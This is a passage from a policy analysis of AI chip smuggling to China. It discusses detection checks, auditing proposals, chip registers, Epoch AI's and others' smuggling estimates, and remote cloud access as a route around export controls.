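The 80% figure assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. That assumption may fail if one broker prepares the certificate, invoice and data-centre lease. A broker who lies carefully will make all three agree, so a seller who compares them will find nothing wrong. If the broker is honest but a clerk mistypes the buyer's address, the error may appear in all three documents and look like three separate warning signs.

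In a second version of the example, a review of papers from the broker who supplied the customs declaration replaces the bank's check. The review still flags 70% of diverted consignments and 5% of lawful ones overall, but it tends to repeat the customs result. Among consignments that customs flagged, it flags 90% of the diverted ones and 60% of the lawful ones. That leaves 12.6 diverted and 29.4 lawful consignments with two flags, so a consignment with two flags has only a 30% chance of being diverted. At least one of the two checks flags 77% of diverted consignments, compared with 91% with the bank's check.

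In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly supplied false leases, arranged for a friendly auditor and labelled the replicas, so three apparently separate checks depended on the same people. Investigators can look for such overlap by asking, for each record, who would have to lie for it to be false.

### Who holds the records

Because no single organisation has records of a server's whole route, investigators have to compare records from several. These comparisons would be the most useful:

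| Records to compare | What a mismatch could reveal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's serial numbers and the data centre's inventory | Servers that left after delivery | The buyer writes the inventory, and resellers guard their customer lists |
| The seller's invoice and the hub's export declarations | A server sold for use in Malaysia but sent to Hong Kong | Customs secrecy; declarations seldom list serial numbers |
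| The carrier's tracking data and the hub's declarations | Cargo that flew somewhere other than its declared destination | Carriers' duties to customers; transit cargo may have no declaration |
| BIS's licences and export filings, and the hub's import declarations | Goods that never reached the declared buyer | US filings are confidential, and goods shipped from Taiwan have none |
| The seller's deliveries and the data centre's electricity use | A buyer with more servers than it could run | Utilities and tenants treat usage as private |

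Simply comparing two accounts can raise questions. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators to look for Megaspeed's servers, but two said they didn't have any, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Grunewald. The servers may have moved since the visit, or an operator may not have known which company owned the machines in a rented hall. Dated serial-number lists would make either explanation easy to check.

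Sharing information is hard even between governments that want to cooperate. Singapore's police say their requests to the United States have produced little, and Malaysia has had to ask the United States who imported its chips. Companies that exchange customer lists with rivals may also break competition law.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS set up an online platform where exporters would upload their customer checks. Software would compare these with licences, export filings and serial-number counts, then flag any large customer without a report. BIS could also give accredited auditors secure access to the relevant filings. The platform would be good at finding missing paperwork, but a false report that matched a false licence application would pass.

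### A register of chips

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register for calling in chips at short notice, which would also give investigators a single list to check other evidence against. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would also verify the disposal of chips that owners declared broken or obsolete, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

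If a server registered in Johor appeared in a repair request from Shanghai, a register would let the manufacturer see the conflict at once. If two owners reported the same serial number, one of the labels would probably be a copy. Today an investigator might need records from four companies to notice either problem.

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge the main objection, which is that some foreign resellers and governments may not cooperate. A smuggler could also keep reporting that a server was in Johor after moving it, so BIS would still need inspections to check the entries. Nobody has published a detailed cost estimate for the register. The database itself might be fairly cheap, but tracing the owners of chips sold since 2022 would be expensive.

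### Paying private auditors

Independent auditors could do many of the inspections for which BIS lacks staff. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald describes a plan that would require importers to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. The auditors could be accounting firms, new specialists or testing companies such as SGS. They would make random visits, count the servers and examine a few closely. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor who did not follow it.

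The plan's estimates for every million AI chips are:

- about 70 inspections a month, with more visits to larger sites;
- a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months;
- a cost of $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

BIS would need three full-time staff for two to five months to start the programme, and 6 to 14 to run it.

Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so the budget allows about $3,000 for each. That seems low for a visit that could involve flights, test equipment and several days' work. But even at $30,000 a visit, inspections would cost only 0.05% of the purchase price, so expense is not a strong objection.

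Detection speed is more of a problem. In the Supermicro case, $510 million of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks, so detection after six months would have come too late to stop them, though it could still have stopped the buyer's later orders. The 95% figure also depends on inspectors being able to recognise a replica.

Auditors would also depend on importers for their fees, so a firm known for strictness might lose customers. Accreditation reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. An audit is also only as reliable as the information the auditor receives, as NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out. This is a bigger problem for audits of customer files than for surprise visits.

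### How well each check might work

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks by how reliably each would detect a violation by state-linked buyers, companies using shell firms, or professional brokers.

| Check | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
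| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location from signal delay | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power sold by cloud companies | Medium | Relatively invasive |

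A "high" check is difficult for all three kinds of adversary to evade. A sophisticated adversary could get past a "medium" check, and a moderately resourced adversary could defeat a "low" check alone.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. Nobody has tested the ten checks on a known set of diverted servers, so "high" doesn't correspond to a known percentage. Some ratings also assume favourable conditions, such as inspectors who can recognise replicas and chips that are switched on.

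The researchers recommend monitoring all running chips by signal delay, following up anomalies with video, and sending inspectors to the riskiest sites. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology also see location signals mainly as a way to decide where to look. Current prototypes are accurate to within a few hundred miles, and Hanoi is only about 100 miles from China, so a lawful server in Hanoi could trigger a false alarm.

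### Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000

None of these checks gives the total number of smuggled chips. The most detailed public estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, measured here by 8-bit operations per second. An older A100 counts as about a third of one, and a newer B200 as more than two.

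The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The estimate includes only chips that physically entered China.

Epoch AI used two methods. The first starts from known allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 and the missing Megaspeed chips for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for unreported smuggling.

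A simplified version shows how this works. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others gives about 191,000. Suppose the reports are 80% accurate, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, and a quarter of smuggling has come to light:

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method. The detection rate affects the estimate most. In the simplified version, a detection rate of 10% gives 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% gives 190,000.

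Epoch AI's estimate of the detection rate for chip smuggling has a median of about 25%, with a 90% range of 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote. Epoch AI based the estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Chip smuggling may be quite different, since a warehouse of missing servers is easier to notice than a false tax return but may be in a country where US investigators have little access.

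This detection rate also covers much more than the shipments that customs stops. It includes smuggling that investigators or journalists discover years later, and one arrest can expose dozens of earlier deliveries.

The second method starts with sellers in China, where reselling the chips is legal. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and estimated how many chips each sold. If 75 vendors sold 2,000 chips each, for example, they would have sold 150,000 in total. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which would raise the year's total to 183,000. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

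The vendor counts come mostly from journalists. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. Some shops may have been exaggerating or advertising the same stock, and other sellers may have avoided reporters.

The two results are close, but they aren't fully independent. Both rely on press reports, and some of the chips on sale in China probably came from the diversion cases. Epoch AI combined the results by averaging simulated values from each, which narrows the interval and raises the median. If both methods share an error, the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval.

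### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two earlier estimates give somewhat lower figures. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Aqib Zakaria made the other for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Epoch AI compares them in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
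| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Cumulative | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Much of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI's cumulative chip count is only 23% higher, but its estimate of computing capacity is 47% higher because it assumes that more of the 2025 chips were B200s and B300s.

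The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method for its vendor estimate. If CNAS misjudged the average vendor's sales, the error could affect all three estimates.

ChinaTalk also tried a more independent check, comparing separate estimates of China's computing supply and demand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up lawful imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and Western cloud access, and reaches about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by a colleague of Zakaria's, estimates that China's AI work requires 2.8 million. The two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand, though the second concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Agreement on the total also can't verify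 the smuggling estimate, because raising it by 200,000 and lowering domestic production by the same amount would leave the total unchanged.

### Later evidence and Nvidia's position

Evidence published since April 2026 could raise or lower the estimate. Willy Sun's guilty plea makes the Supermicro allegations more credible. The $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures could represent about 85,000 H100s, but some of them may already be in Epoch AI's list of cases.

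Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, which is evidence against their diversion to China. If none of them went there, the result of the simplified calculation falls from about 610,000 to 430,000. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

In November 2026, The Information reported an unproven allegation that former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China through Chinese companies. It cited two people who know her. The chips were worth at least $7.5 billion, according to Grunewald's summary. The 240,000 chips would exceed the total in all of Epoch AI's listed cases, which is about 157,000. Adding the two figures could count some chips twice, because it is unclear how many of the 240,000 Megaspeed had bought.

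Nvidia disputed for years that the trade existed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. In June 2026 he told shareholders that data centres built with smuggled chips were unworkable (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). On 3 December he told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

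This admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not how much. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to share information with the government. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

Very large data centres need regular repairs and technical support, so it is plausible that smuggled ones don't work, but Chinese buyers seem willing to take the risk. The black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Few people would pay that for equipment they expected to be useless. The rising price also suggests that supply was not keeping up with demand, so enforcement may be having some effect.

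### Why $13.4 million isn't a share of $2.5 billion

C4ADS's open-record investigation, published as *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), found $13.4 million of restricted chips in shipment data. Prosecutors say that a single buyer in the Supermicro case bought $2.5 billion of servers, almost 190 times as much. It would be wrong to conclude that shipment records reveal about 0.5% of smuggling, for several reasons:

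- The $13.4 million is the value of shipments recorded as going to Hong Kong or China. The $2.5 billion is what the buyer paid Supermicro, and prosecutors have specified only $510 million that reached China.
- C4ADS searched for routes through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, while press reports place the Supermicro buyer in Thailand.
- C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named a restricted chip. Prosecutors had access to private messages and company files.
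- The shipment records may be incomplete but are real customs entries. Most of the prosecution's figure is still an allegation.

The two sets of shipments may not overlap at all. A better test would be to take the servers in a proven case, search commercial databases for each delivery, and count how many deliveries an outsider could have found. Nobody has published such a test for AI servers.

### Chips that never leave the hub

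A Chinese company can use restricted chips without importing them. Suppose a cloud company installs 1,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, and rents them to a customer in Beijing. The import declaration is accurate, the serial numbers match and an inspector finds every server in place. Trade statistics, cargo searches and location signals all correctly show that the chips are there.

Remote use is probably at least as important as smuggling. Grunewald estimates that remotely used and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

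To detect remote use, an auditor needs the cloud company's billing records, customer contracts and usage logs. Avellar and Grunewald propose calculating each customer's use as follows:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak for 30 days performs roughly 10²⁴ operations (989 trillion per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds × 1,000 chips). The auditor can compare this figure with the customer's bill. The calculation shows how much computing a customer bought, but not who was behind the customer's name or what they used it for.

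A customer can also spread its work over several providers. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold for data centres serving Chinese companies at about 760 H100s. A customer that rented 700 from each of ten unconnected providers would have 7,000 without reaching the threshold at any of them. Some experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought thresholds might have to be ten times lower to prevent this. Here, that would mean monitoring customers with as few as 76 H100s, including many universities and start-ups.

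Providers would then need to compare customers' payments, identities and working patterns, perhaps through a system like the one banks use to share signs of fraud. That would expose information about many lawful users. Other experts in the group argued that a fairly high threshold would be enough, because the largest AI training projects use far more computing than ordinary work.

There is also a case for allowing remote use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing before the November rule, suggested that it lets the US government see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps customers for American technology and preserves a source of leverage, since an American provider can cut off access to a rented server but would struggle to recover a smuggled one from China. However, the government's view of Chinese companies is useful only if providers know who their customers are.

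### New routes and the cost to lawful trade

Tighter controls on one route can increase traffic on another. Tang and Tran expect some Chinese companies to turn to smuggled hardware if they can no longer rent hardware abroad. Easier legal access to H200s, by contrast, could reduce demand for overseas cloud services.

Nvidia's recent measures could help test whether smuggling replaces lost cloud rentals. In November 2026 it reportedly told overseas cloud partners to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China. Providers could still earn up to 49% from Chinese customers, but those that depend on China would have to cut back. One provider complained that the change would "definitely hurt business" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). If smuggling increases over the following months, some of the increase may be replacing lost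 rentals.

Nvidia will also require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for proving a chip's identity and location. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and its records feed into BIS audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The requirement should make it harder to move chips from a known cloud company, so smugglers may prefer buyers who claim to use the servers themselves.

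A shift in routes makes enforcement results hard to interpret. If Malaysia seizes fewer servers next year, smugglers may have given up, found better disguises or moved to another country. An increase in seizures could reflect more smuggling or better inspections. Epoch AI's detection rate is based on cases from 2024 and 2025, so it may not apply to newer smuggling methods.

Most of the delays from these checks fall on companies that have done nothing wrong. In the example at the start of this section, customs flagged 49 lawful consignments along with 14 diverted ones. Suppose each consignment contained 20 eight-chip servers and customs held it for ten days. If the owners could have rented out each chip for $2 an hour, the delay would cost them about $77,000 per consignment, or $3.8 million for all 49. The 14 diverted consignments would be worth $84 million at $300,000 a server, so a government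 might think the delays worthwhile, but the lawful owners would bear the cost unless the government compensated them.

Smaller resellers may find the new requirements especially hard to meet because they have fewer compliance staff than Dell or Supermicro. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that opened its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia earlier in 2026. Nvidia provides the tracking software free, but a reseller still has to persuade its customers to install it and explain any gaps in the data. If many lawful buyers switch to other suppliers, smugglers may make up a larger share of those who remain, and investigators would have to recalculate their initial odds that a buyer is a smuggler.
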